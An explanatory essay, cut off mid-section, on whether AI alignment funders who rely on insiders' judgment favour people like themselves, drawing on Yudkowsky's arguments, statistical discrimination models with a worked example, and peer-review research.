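# Insularity and affinity bias when alignment researchers are chosen by insider judgment

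## Why would a funder set credentials aside and trust insiders' judgment?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values. Outside the AI companies, private donors pay for much of it. Some of those donors, and the funds that distribute their money, give little weight to degrees and publications when choosing whom to support. They rely on the judgment of people already in the field, who know applicants personally or have read their posts on a few internet forums. Critics object that this rewards people for belonging to a community and agreeing with its founders.

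Suppose a fund can pay one more researcher for a year and has two applicants left. The first has a doctorate in physics and twenty published papers, one of which won a prize, but has never worked on alignment. The second has no degree. She has spent two years writing forum posts about how an AI system might mislead the people who train it, and several researchers the fund trusts think highly of the posts.

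The physicist has legible signals, meaning evidence of ability that an outsider can check, such as a degree, a publication or a prize. A donor who knows no physics can still confirm that the university awarded the doctorate. The case for the forum writer rests on illegible judgment, an assessment of a person or idea that depends on the judge's own understanding and that outsiders cannot readily check. Only someone who understands the problem can tell whether her posts are right, and everyone else has to take that person's word for it.

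She is also an insider, meaning that the judges know her personally or through her forum writing, while the physicist is an outsider. She may well be the better choice, but the evaluator (the person who recommends or decides the grant) may prefer her because of affinity bias, the tendency to rate people higher because they resemble the judge in background, friends, vocabulary or opinions. Insularity describes a whole field whose money, judges, applicants and critics come mostly from one social circle. Judges in an insular field can still be scrupulous, and affinity bias can also occur in a field full of strangers.

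### The forums and the funders

Much of the writing in question appears on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community (people who set out to improve their own reasoning) where alignment researchers regularly meet. Its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits only authors whom existing members trust. Many of the donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good by picking tractable, high-impact causes and that took up the risks of AI early. These descriptions are based on *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a critical article in Transformer, a news outlet whose main funder is one of the institutions concerned.

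That funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It is by far the largest funder of AI safety work and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform that also makes grants. The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. Its parent organisation, in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), counted more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and the decision to close the fund in August 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which dates from 2019, distributes money from the donor Jaan Tallinn, and since 2026 some from Moskovitz, on the advice of part-time evaluators.

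### Yudkowsky's case against credentials

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago, and the modern alignment field grew out of his work. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he lists his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. In points 38 to 41, he turns from the technical problem to the people working on it, and argues against choosing researchers by their credentials. The argument is easiest to follow starting from point 40.

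He observes there that people acquire a visible reputation for genius in fields with tight feedback loops, where anyone can see right away whether a result is good. A programmer, for example, finds out within the hour whether the program runs. After enough such tests, a strong record is good evidence of ability at that kind of work.

He argues that alignment researchers get no such verdicts on the question that matters. They can experiment on systems too weak to do great harm, but he expects many of the problems to appear first in more capable systems, where a bad enough mistake would leave nobody alive to learn from it. In point 38, he claims that almost everyone in the field works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper claiming success, and that the field has no "recognition function" that would pick out real progress if it took place. He therefore thinks a billion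 dollars would buy mostly noise. If he is right, a publication record inside alignment is weak evidence too, and the physicist would gain little by taking a year to build one. MIRI's edited version of the essay, last updated in May 2025, keeps this passage but omits points 39 to 41 from the final section.

Yudkowsky gives three reasons to doubt that proven talent in other fields will transfer to alignment. People who do great work with quick feedback might not do so without it. They also chose a field where their talent would show, even if humanity needed them more elsewhere. And they probably lack the ability alignment demands, because hardly anyone has it.

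The last of these is a point about base rates, which an example with invented numbers makes clearer. Suppose one person in a hundred has the ability, and those who have it are five times as likely as everyone else to hold a brilliant record in some other field. The odds that a candidate has the ability are 1 to 99 before the funder looks at the record, and 5 to 99, or about one chance in twenty-one, if the record is brilliant. The record is informative, but a funder who relies on it alone will still be wrong about nineteen times in twenty.

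Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people who are genuinely interested and have done their reading, especially those still in their 20s, have better odds of making a core contribution than a random person. But he denies that a donor could pay recognized geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. He argues that these geniuses would not know where the real difficulties lie and could not tell good work from bad. Funders could not tell either, unless he stood over their shoulders evaluating everything, which he says he lacks the stamina to do. He would be somewhat more hopeful if funders separated the promise to pay well for good work after it is done from the promise to pay people in advance because they might produce it.

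Yudkowsky cannot say what a funder should look for instead of credentials. In point 39 he describes an ability to notice lethal difficulties without being argued into it, and calls it "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery to me". He does not know how to train it into others, but guesses that it has to do with "security mindset" (roughly, the habit of looking for the ways a system could fail) and with refusing to play out scripts. He comes nearest to a test in point 41, where he writes that reading the essay and agreeing with it does not make anyone a core researcher, and that a peer of his could have written it from scratch, unprompted. A critic could reply that this test selects for people who resemble Yudkowsky.

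Yudkowsky's argument gives little support to funders who rely on insiders, because it lowers the value of credentials without raising the value of anything else. If the field cannot recognise progress, the insiders who judge applicants cannot recognise it either, and the forum writer faces the same base rate as the physicist. Respected posts may raise her odds fivefold or hardly at all; Yudkowsky offers no estimate. He exempts only himself from this doubt about judges, and he has since become one of the fifteen part-time evaluators that Manifund lists at Lightcone Commons, a funding platform launched in 2026 that expects about $45 million to be granted in its first round.

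How much weight credentials deserve also depends on the premise about feedback. Much alignment research consists of quick experiments on today's AI models. If success at these experiments predicts success with far more capable systems, funders should look for a strong record in machine learning. If the hard problems appear only later, as Yudkowsky expects, quick results measure skill at something else. People who disagree about how difficult alignment is will therefore disagree about the value of a credential, regardless of the applicant.

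### The funders' own reasons

Funders who rely on insiders have given more modest reasons than Yudkowsky's, and most of these hold even if he is wrong about the field. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund gave one in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). The fund had largely trusted people who spend most of their time doing the kind of work it wanted to support, and a minority of their time on grants. The manager argued that full-time grantmakers have little contact with the work and rarely understand any area deeply enough to back a promising idea that has low status. Credentials don't help much with such ideas, since degrees and prizes tend to follow status.

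Credentials also lag behind the work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years in the rest of the world. Many researchers post their results online without waiting, so the applicant with the newest idea may well have the shortest publication record.

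Strangers also take more work to vet. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that he can simply message someone he already knows, but has to investigate a random person from the internet. For a $25,000 grant, a thorough investigation could cost a noticeable fraction of the grant itself.

Funders also have reason to look past credentials if they expect a few grants to produce most of the value. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing and the occasional great success to make up for the rest. A funder who believes this will worry less about wasting a small grant than about rejecting a founder who would have had one of those successes, and a degree requirement mainly guards against wasted grants. This reasoning doesn't show that insiders can identify such founders.

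Manifund offers some evidence that insiders can spot such people. It runs a programme that gives individual grantmakers budgets to spend at their own discretion, and it looks for grantmakers with "taste, capacity, dealflow", where dealflow is the ability to hear about promising projects early. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) cites Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 from four of these grantmakers in August 2023. Timaeus grew and merged with an organisation called Resolution, and through the merger shared in a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund argues that when a few big successes account for most of a programme's value, a few examples are enough to prove that value. This seems too quick, because Manifund chose the example after seeing how it turned out, and we can't tell whether a panel that cared about credentials would have missed it. The success, as Manifund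 describes it, also consists largely of a bigger grant from another funder in the same community, so one group of insiders is vouching for the taste of another.

### What the critics claim

Critics accept a fair amount of this. Transformer acknowledges that insularity can be very efficient, and sources told its reporter that people in the field generally handle their conflicts of interest in good faith. The critics' charge, which doesn't depend on bad faith, is that when two applicants are equally promising, the one who knows the judges better or agrees with them more is more likely to get the money, and that the field has few ways to find or undo such mistakes. This charge combines four separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

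The first claim is that judges favour people they know. A contributor to *Criticism Thread*, an online discussion of what Open Philanthropy should improve, listed four San Francisco Bay Area alignment organisations that had received substantial funding over two years. The contributor alleged that a leader at three of them was, or had been, the partner of an Open Philanthropy grantmaker. Even if every detail is right, a list of funded organisations cannot show how connected applicants fare compared with unconnected ones. Some overlap is bound to occur in a small field. A reader commenting on the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement was sure that many recipients of the remaining money would be friends and former colleagues of the grantmakers, and thought this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. Knowing applicants also gives grantmakers real information about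 them, so a higher success rate for insiders does not by itself show favouritism. It would be stronger evidence if insiders who barely qualified for funding went on to do worse than outsiders who barely qualified.

Judges may also favour people who agree with them, including people they have never met. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers) "misguided". Transformer reports that he attributed the surge to the sentiments of the leadership of Anthropic, an AI company, and of associated grantmakers. Requiring evaluators to step aside when a friend applies would not address this kind of preference. Judges can reply that if their view of the problem is correct, an applicant who shares it has understood something important, but judges with a mistaken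 view would say the same.

Critics' third claim is that having few funders makes both errors hard to escape. An applicant whom one evaluator misjudges can try another, but this helps only if the other evaluator thinks differently. Having more funders would bring a risk that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse: when many parties can each act alone, the most optimistic may fund a harmful project that all the others rejected. Michael Plant discussed this with Stefan Schubert in April 2022, in the comments on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* (2022). Plant granted that dispersed funders will sometimes support projects that nobody should fund, but replied that central funders will sometimes reject projects that somebody should fund. He wrote that it is not obvious from conjecture alone which error is larger.

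The fourth claim is that outsiders cannot readily check an illegible judgment when it is made, and if Yudkowsky is right about feedback, it will take years for results to show whether the judgment was right. Donors therefore have to trust particular people. The Long-Term Future Fund's manager, explaining why the fund would close instead of passing its name to a new team, said its track record mostly reflected "particular people's judgement". In *EA is too reliant on personal connections*, a member of the effective altruism community suggests that the movement's leaders owe their legitimacy to being only a few acquaintances away from the average member, and that this legitimacy weakens as membership grows, but admits to having no evidence for this.

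Funders differ in how much they let outsiders see. Three of the twelve evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round chose to stay anonymous, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The announcement gives the sum each group of evaluators recommended for each listed organisation, but not the reasons. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, has promised to publish quarterly reports with a representative selection of its grants and why it made them, the first before the end of 2026.

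## How can honest judges end up favouring people like themselves?

A judge who wants only to fund the best research can still give most of the money to her own circle. This can happen in at least six ways, and the earliest starts before she opens an application.

### Six routes to favouritism

People apply only for grants they have heard of. If a small fund announces a round on LessWrong, or its evaluators mention it to friends, it will mostly get applications from LessWrong readers and those friends. If the physicist from the earlier example never applies, the judge can treat every application fairly and still fund only insiders, and the fund will have no record of the physicist. Discouragement can also keep outsiders from applying. Becker's Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), describes how a belief that some group is less productive can lead its members to invest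 less in training, which makes the belief true. A physicist who expects funders to ignore strangers has little reason to spend a year learning alignment.

The judge understands some applications better than others. The forum writer uses concepts that the judge uses every day, so the judge can find a weak step in the argument. The physicist's proposal may use other terms and rest on other assumptions, and the judge may be unable to tell whether a strange passage is deep or confused. The judge therefore has better information about insiders than about outsiders, whether the applicants are strong or weak.

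She may also take agreement with her own views as a sign of competence, so two judges with opposite views of interpretability research would each think the people who agree with them are perceptive. Sociologists of science call this cognitive particularism, a preference for work from one's own school of thought, whether or not one knows the author.

Judges often know and like applicants who have been their friends, housemates or colleagues. Someone who has worked with an applicant knows whether she finishes what she starts, which an application form wouldn't show. He also likes her, and will have to see her after a rejection. It's hard for him to tell how much of his warm recommendation comes from what he knows and how much from affection. A rule that he must step aside keeps his affection out of the decision, but it also excludes what he knows about her work.

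Grantees may later become evaluators, because a fund that wants judges who know the work will naturally look among its past grantees. If the earlier judges understood insiders' applications best, most of those grantees will be insiders, who will also understand other insiders best. This can happen without anyone intending it. The new judges also have another reason to trust the old procedure, because it chose them.

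Finally, honest judges can go on favouring people like themselves when they get no feedback that would expose the mistake. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, doubted that employers' mistaken beliefs could explain lasting discrimination, because a firm that overpays one group of workers will lose business to a firm that judges them correctly. They allowed an exception when all current and potential employers make the same error. A charitable fund faces less of this competitive pressure than any firm. It loses no revenue when it rejects an excellent outsider, and it sees only its grantees' results, not what rejected applicants would have done with the money. If Yudkowsky is right about feedback, the fund will learn little even from its grantees' results.

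### Information and taste

Some of these routes depend on judges having better information about insiders, and others on judges liking insiders more. Economists studying race and sex in hiring have separated the two since the 1970s. Becker had earlier treated discrimination as a taste. In his account, employers, workers or customers may prefer not to deal with some group, and a "discrimination coefficient" represents how strong that preference is.

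Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, showed that an employer with no distaste for any group might still treat groups differently. He compared the employer to a traveller in a strange town who always dines outside the hotel. The hotel's food would sometimes have been better, but the rule is rational if the traveller thinks the hotel is worse at least half the time and finding out about individual restaurants would be too much trouble. In his formal model, the employer gives each applicant a test, and the score equals the applicant's promise plus a random error. Phelps first considered employers who think one group is less qualified on average, then employers who think the test measures one group's promise with less error. The second case is closer to the alignment funder's situation, since a funder can believe outsiders are just as good and still find them harder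 to assess.

The groups in these models don't have to be races or sexes. In their survey *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, Fang and Moro (2010) point out that people sometimes choose the characteristic that defines their group, such as club membership or language. Belonging to a forum is another example.

A remedy for judges' taste for people like themselves may do nothing about a gap in their information, and the reverse is also true. Phelps mentions in a footnote that the Boston Symphony Orchestra auditioned candidates from behind an opaque screen. A screen works against taste, because judges cannot favour a friend they don't recognise, but it does not make an unfamiliar proposal easier to understand. For an information gap, Aigner and Cain expected employers to seek tests designed for the group that existing tests measure badly, such as tests for foreign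 workers in their own language.

Phelps wrote, "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical." This would hold even if, as a defender of insider judgment could argue, only discrimination based on taste counts as favouritism.

### A worked example

Suppose that the quality of applicants follows the same bell curve among insiders and outsiders, with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge never observes quality itself. She gets a reading, equal to quality plus a random error, and the error has variance 0.25 for insiders and 4 for outsiders. Her best estimate, in the formula that Aigner and Cain use, is

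expected quality = r × reading + (1 − r) × group mean,

where r, the reliability of the reading, is the variance of quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Here r is 1/1.25 = 0.8 for insiders and 1/5 = 0.2 for outsiders. Both group means are 0, so the second term vanishes. The judge should multiply an insider's reading by 0.8 and an outsider's by 0.2, because an impressive reading of an outsider is mostly luck.

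The judge funds anyone whose expected quality exceeds 1, so an insider needs a reading above 1.25 and an outsider needs one above 5. Readings of outsiders vary more, but not enough to make up the difference. Expected quality has a standard deviation of √0.8, or 0.89, among insiders and √0.2, or 0.45, among outsiders, so the bar is 1.12 standard deviations above the mean for insiders and 2.24 for outsiders. About 13.2% of insiders and 1.3% of outsiders clear it, even though the groups are equally good and the judge has no preference between them.

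The gap is widest for the applicants a funder most wants to find. Among applicants with a true quality of 2, who are better than about 98% of the field, the judge will fund 93% of insiders and 7% of outsiders.

At the bottom of the scale, the same caution helps outsiders. A reading of −2 gives an insider an expected quality of −1.6 and an outsider −0.4. An employer who hired everyone and paid each worker according to expected quality would pay the two groups the same on average. But grants go only to the top-rated applicants, so outsiders never benefit from the caution that helps them at the bottom. Aigner and Cain call this the "selection-truncation model", and they thought it more relevant to college admissions, which have much in common with a competitive grant round, than to the labour market.

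The imbalance grows when funding is scarcer. If the judge raises the bar from 1 to 1.5, she funds 4.7% of insiders and 0.04% of outsiders, so an insider's chances go from about ten times an outsider's to more than a hundred times. Cornell and Welch (1996), in *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, proved a similar general result for employers who judge candidates from their own group more accurately. When such an employer hires the best prospect from a large pool, that prospect will probably share the employer's background, even if everyone knows that the groups do not differ. As Fang and Moro explain, the probability that the group judged more accurately fills every position approaches one as the number of candidates per position grows.

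The example also shows how the pattern can continue when grantees become evaluators. With the bar at 1 and equal numbers of applicants from each group, insiders receive about 91% of the grants. If the fund then picks new evaluators at random from its grantees, about nine in ten of them will be insiders.

If the judge also has a taste for insiders and adds 0.3 to each one's expected quality before comparing it with the bar, an insider needs only 0.7 to be funded. She then funds 21.7% of insiders and still 1.3% of outsiders, though most of that difference existed without the taste. The insiders she funds only because of her taste have an average quality of 0.84. Her taste wrongs the roughly 4.6% of outsiders whose expected quality is between 0.7 and 1, because she rejects them all but would fund insiders with the same prospects.

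| | Insiders, no bonus | Insiders, bonus of 0.3 | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share funded | 13.2% | 21.7% | 1.3% |
| Average quality of those funded | 1.45 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| Expected quality of the weakest person funded | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

### Why comparing grantees' average results misleads

Even the unbiased judge funds insiders at ten times the rate of outsiders, so an obvious way to check for bias is to compare how the grantees turned out. Becker proposed this kind of check, now called the outcome test. If the minority borrowers a bank approves repay more often than its other borrowers, the bank has probably held minority applicants to a higher standard.

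The test fails in the worked example. With the bonus, funded insiders average 1.21 and funded outsiders 1.16, so a fund that compared the two would conclude it had been slightly too hard on insiders. Without the bonus, the averages are 1.45 and 1.16, and the fund would conclude it had favoured outsiders, although it had favoured neither group. The bonus would have to exceed about 0.37 before funded outsiders had the higher average.

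The averages are misleading because they include people far above the bar. The judge can identify an outstanding insider with some confidence, so many of the insiders she funds clear the bar easily. She is hardly ever that sure of an outsider, so nearly all the outsiders she funds have an expected quality close to 1. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates it with police searches. Suppose each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and each black driver either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance, regardless of race, will find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the black drivers. An outcome test would wrongly suggest that they search black drivers too readily.

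Simoiu and colleagues also constructed two situations with identical statistics and opposite biases. In both, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. In the first situation, police search red drivers when they suspect at least a 30% chance of guilt and blue drivers at 35%, so they are harder on red drivers. In the second, the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so police are harder on blue drivers. The second situation arises because the guilty are easier to tell from the innocent in the blue group. More data on search rates and average results could not distinguish the two situations.

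Combining success rates with approval rates does better under some conditions. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, infer discrimination against a group only if judges approve its members less often and the approved members do better. They proved that this conclusion is always correct if, roughly, the two groups are about equally hard to judge, and found that this held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and policing. Insiders and outsiders fail this condition almost by definition, because the main argument for insider judgment is that insiders are easier to judge. In Gaebler and Goel's example of what can then go wrong, a bank applies the same 50% standard to everybody, approves 38% of one group and 50% of the other, and sees repayment rates of 67% and 62% respectively. The combined test wrongly indicates discrimination. In the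 grant example, it fails to detect the bonus of 0.3, because funded outsiders do slightly worse than funded insiders.

Bias shows among marginal applicants, those who only just cleared or only just missed the bar. The weakest insider the biased judge funds has an expected quality of 0.7, while the weakest outsider she funds has an expected quality of 1.0. Without the bonus for insiders, both would have an expected quality of 1.0, even if she judges insiders much more accurately.

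Marginal cases are hard to identify in real data. In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2017) did it by studying courts in Miami and Philadelphia, which assign defendants to bail judges more or less at random. Some judges release more people than others, and the extra people a lenient judge releases are the marginal cases. Among these, white defendants were 19.8 percentage points more likely than black defendants to be rearrested before their cases ended, which suggests that judges held black defendants to a stricter standard. A simple comparison of averages in the same data pointed, if anything, to bias against white defendants.

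Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy questioned whether this test at the margin is logically valid, and Arnold, Dobbie and Yang replied that their critics had used a different and incomplete definition of racial bias. Even if its logic is sound, a marginal comparison can't distinguish dislike from honest error, because a judge who underestimates a group sets the same bar as one who dislikes it. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang suspected error in the bail courts, because black and white judges showed the same bias and the least experienced part-time judges showed the most. A marginal comparison also can't detect an information gap. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* notes that tests of this type do not address statistical discrimination. An alignment fund could pass such a test while funding 13.2% of insiders and 1.3% of equally good outsiders.

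Both causes can occur together. In an early version of that work, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated that discrimination in bail decisions came partly from racial bias and partly from statistical discrimination. They also estimated that less precise information about the risk posed by black defendants contributed to the statistical discrimination.

### What the model leaves out

The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody has measured how accurately alignment funders judge insiders and outsiders. The example also assumes that the two groups of applicants are equally good. Outsiders may be weaker on average if anyone with a theory can fill in the form while insiders apply only after a friend has told them the idea is promising. An accurate judge would then rate an outsider lower than an insider whose application looked equally good, as in Phelps's model of groups with different averages.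 Outsiders may instead be stronger on average if only the unusually determined ones apply.

Groups that start out equal may also end up with different skills. Fang and Moro describe a model by Lundberg and Startz in which workers choose how much to invest in their skills, and invest in proportion to how reliably the employer can judge those skills. If that reliability were 0.8 for insiders and 0.2 for outsiders, outsiders would invest a quarter as much as insiders. Real outsiders could instead spend the effort on becoming insiders.

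Perhaps the most generous assumption is that the judge knows how accurate her readings are. Suppose she believes that her error for insiders has variance 0.25 when it is really 1, because she has been mistaking agreement with her own opinions for insight. She still multiplies their readings by 0.8, when she should multiply by 0.5. She funds 18.8% of insiders, and the weakest of them has a true expected quality of about 0.63, which is lower than under the deliberate bonus. Mistaking agreement for competence can therefore do as much damage as favouring friends, even though this judge likes insiders no more than outsiders and sincerely believes she is applying one standard.

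The example also assumes a single judge and unlimited money. With a fixed budget, each insider funded only because of the bonus takes a grant from someone else, who may be an outsider or a better insider. Several judges could correct one another's errors, but only to the extent that their errors differ.

Finally, the judge in the example cares only about expected quality, not uncertainty. Aigner and Cain considered employers who dislike uncertainty and mark down applicants they cannot assess well, which would hurt outsiders further. A funder who hopes for a few great successes should instead favour the more uncertain applicant when expected quality is equal. Suppose an insider and an outsider each have an expected quality of 1. The chance that true quality exceeds 2 is about 1% for the insider and 13% for the outsider, because the judge knows much less about the outsider. EA Funds has offered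 the belief that rare successes justify many failed grants as a reason to look past credentials. That belief is also a reason to prefer the outsider in a close call. This reasoning no longer applies if the funder fears a harmful project as much as it values a brilliant one, since the outsider is also more likely to turn out much worse than expected.

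## What has research on peer review and hiring found?

The worked example used an imaginary judge and invented numbers. Most measurements of real judges come from peer review, in which researchers assess each other's grant applications and papers, and a few come from promotion and hiring. None of these studies could observe the true quality of the work, so each used a substitute, which is usually the weakest part of the study.

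### Personal ties

In *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, Wennerås and Wold (1997) studied the 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships at the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1995. Five reviewers had scored each applicant's scientific competence from 0 to 4. The council refused to release the scores until a court ruled that they were official documents. Wennerås and Wold then compared the scores with the applicants' publication records.

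Among the measures of productivity, the sum of the impact factors of the journals in which an applicant had published best explained the ratings. (A journal's impact factor is the number of citations its average paper receives in a year.) Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than applicants of the same sex and productivity who had no tie, a bonus about as large as the one for being a man. The council's rules already barred the tied reviewer from scoring the applicant, so the extra points came from the other committee members. A fund that relies on evaluators stepping aside when a friend applies could have the same problem.

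Wennerås and Wold calculated that an applicant without ties needed 67 more impact points to make up the difference (confidence interval 29 to 105), while the average applicant had only 40 in total. The number is large partly because the reviewers gave publications little weight. Each impact point raised the competence score by 0.0033, so doubling the average applicant's record would have added only about 0.13 points to the score.

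Only 12% of the women and 13% of the men had a tie, about 14 people in one year of one competition. The committees may also have known good things about these people that a publication list doesn't show. Wennerås and Wold found that applicants with ties were more productive on average, and counted only the advantage that remained after adjusting for this. But they could adjust only for what they had measured, and their best model explained just under half of the variation in scores.

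Later research has mostly found similar effects. Sandström and Hällsten repeated the analysis on newer applicants in the same Swedish competition and found a 15% bonus for applicants who shared an affiliation with a reviewer, according to *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018). The same paper describes a Korean study in which grant reviewers gave slightly better scores to people from their own present or past institutions. It also describes an Italian study of academic promotions in which evaluators favoured past co-authors and candidates from their own institution. In the Italian data, connections explained only 0.2% of the variation in evaluators' decisions after the researchers had accounted for differences between candidates. Connections therefore cannot explain most of the disagreement among evaluators, though they can still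 help the few candidates who have them a lot.

Similarity of background may matter even without a personal tie. In *Positive bias for European men in peer reviewed applications for faculty position*, Holst and Hägg (2017) updated the Swedish research by studying applicants for faculty posts at the Karolinska Institute, and found that peer review favored European men.

One older result favours the defenders of insider judgment. Laband and Piette (1994) found that articles in economics journals received about four more citations on average when an author had worked or studied at the same institution as the editor than when the authors had no such connection. They had expected this, on the theory that editors use their connections to attract good papers. However, the worked example showed that insiders can have a higher average even when the judge holds them to a lower standard. Editors may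 have recruited some excellent papers from people they knew and also accepted some weak ones.

### Schools of thought

Besides favoring friends, reviewers can favor ideas from their own camp when awarding money. Travis and Collins named this bias "cognitive particularism" in 1991, after observing committees that awarded physics grants. As Teplitskiy and colleagues recount, committee members thought they had to know which camp a referee belonged to before they could interpret the report. When all the reports on one application came from the same camp, a member asked for more because the referees "belonged to a mutual admiration society". These observations show that a committee can notice and correct the bias if at least one member is outside the camp, but they don't show how often it decides a grant.

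Judges can also respond to personal similarity, not only to a shared theory. Teplitskiy and colleagues quote an evaluator from Michèle Lamont's 2009 study of funding panels in the social sciences and humanities. The evaluator had no close connection to an applicant but saw his or her own life and interests in the proposal, and worried that excellence is in some ways "what looks most like you". Lauren Rivera's 2012 research on hiring at elite service firms describes a similar process, cultural matching, in which employers look for people who share their tastes and experiences. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite her work to support the view that diverse outcomes require diverse evaluators.

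Schools of thought are hard to separate from private knowledge when judges have to predict what someone will do. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore studied finished work, where the manuscript should contain everything a reviewer needs. They obtained the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE in 2011 and 2012. PLOS ONE asks reviewers only whether the science is valid and publishes everything that meets this standard. Reviewers therefore gain little by helping a friend or blocking a rival, and their differing views of what is important should not matter.

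The researchers measured closeness by co-authorship. A reviewer who had published with an author of the manuscript was at distance 1, a co-author of a co-author was at distance 2, and everyone else was at distance 3 or more. Among reviewers of the same manuscript, each step closer added about 0.11 points to the rating on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), or 12% of a standard deviation. In the researchers' model, a reviewer had a 7.1% chance of recommending rejection at distance 1 and a 20.4% chance at distance 3 or more.

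Comparing only reviews of the same manuscript lowered the estimate from 0.195 points per step to 0.088, and adding controls for the reviewer's prominence raised it to 0.107. Better or more conventional papers seem to go to closer reviewers. A critic who finds that insiders get higher ratings from an alignment fund, without controlling for application quality, could overestimate favouritism in the same way.

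Teplitskiy and colleagues think schools of thought explain more of the pattern than nepotism does. Their main reason is that reviewers at distance 2, who have never worked with the authors and have little to gain by helping them, still scored papers about 0.09 points higher than reviewers at distance 3 or more. They call this evidence suggestive. People two steps apart in a small field may still know and like each other, and PLOS ONE then let authors nominate reviewers. Authors had nominated more than half of the co-authors who reviewed their papers, presumably expecting sympathy.

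The researchers also had no measure of true quality, so they could not say whether close reviewers were too kind or distant reviewers too harsh. They studied only one discipline, which mixes methods from several others, so its schools of thought may be unusually distinct. Closeness and the two controls for prominence together explained less than 1% of the variation between reviewers of the same manuscript.

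Most of the disagreement had no identifiable source. The reliability of the reviews was 0.19, where 1 means that reviewers agree perfectly and 0 means that they agree no more than by chance. Journals that also ask about importance and novelty get similar figures. So even telling reviewers to judge only validity did not produce agreement or remove favouritism. In the published version, *The sociology of scientific validity* (2018), Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues conclude that excluding closely connected reviewers will not be enough and recommend recruiting reviewers from different professional networks.

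### Better informed and more biased

Insider judgment could still be the best option if the value of insiders' knowledge outweighs their bias. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) compared the two at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research. An earlier working paper, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), set out the approach using almost 100,000 grant applications.

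Li treated an applicant as close to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work, and used later citations to measure a project's quality. Bias and knowledge should affect funding differently. If reviewers are only biased towards applicants close to them, those applicants will have a higher chance of funding at every level of quality. If reviewers are only better informed about them, they will fund more of the good projects and fewer of the bad ones, so the chance of funding will rise more steeply with quality.

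Li found that reviewers close to an applicant's work were both biased and better informed. According to Teplitskiy and colleagues, an applicant's chance of winning the grant rose by 2.2% for each additional permanent panel member who had cited the applicant. But panels with close reviewers were also better at picking out the projects that later earned many citations. Li estimated that excluding closely linked reviewers would reduce bias but lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, as reported in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). She concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

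Li's finding is probably the best evidence for the defenders of insider judgment. Even if insiders favour their own, replacing them may not help a fund, because neutral judges may make more mistakes. But the advantage Li found is small, and it depends on citations being a fair measure of quality. People in a popular subfield cite each other a lot, so reviewers who favour fashionable work will look well informed if success is measured by citations. The NIH reviewers also knew who the applicants were and discussed them as a group, so the effect of working on similar subjects is hard to separate from personal acquaintance or the influence of other panel members.

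Li thinks the bias can do harm. She told the American Economic Association that a field which looks like an old boys' club may put off students outside the club. Love, a science writer at the Kellogg School of Management, quotes her asking whether researchers who expect bias against their field would still put effort into a good application. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a survey from the 1980s in which nearly 40% of applicants for US cancer research grants regarded the review system as an "old boys' network".

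### When closeness makes judges harsher

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment with a real grant competition at an American medical school, which attracted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished faculty members, some from this area and others from outside it, and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each. These evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it, which yielded 2,130 ratings.

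In the other studies, editors or administrators decided who would review what, but Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators to proposals at random. They measured the distance between an evaluator and a proposal by comparing the standard medical keywords that described the proposal with those that described the evaluator's own papers. Because assignment was random, the quality of a proposal cannot explain any difference between the scores of close and distant evaluators.

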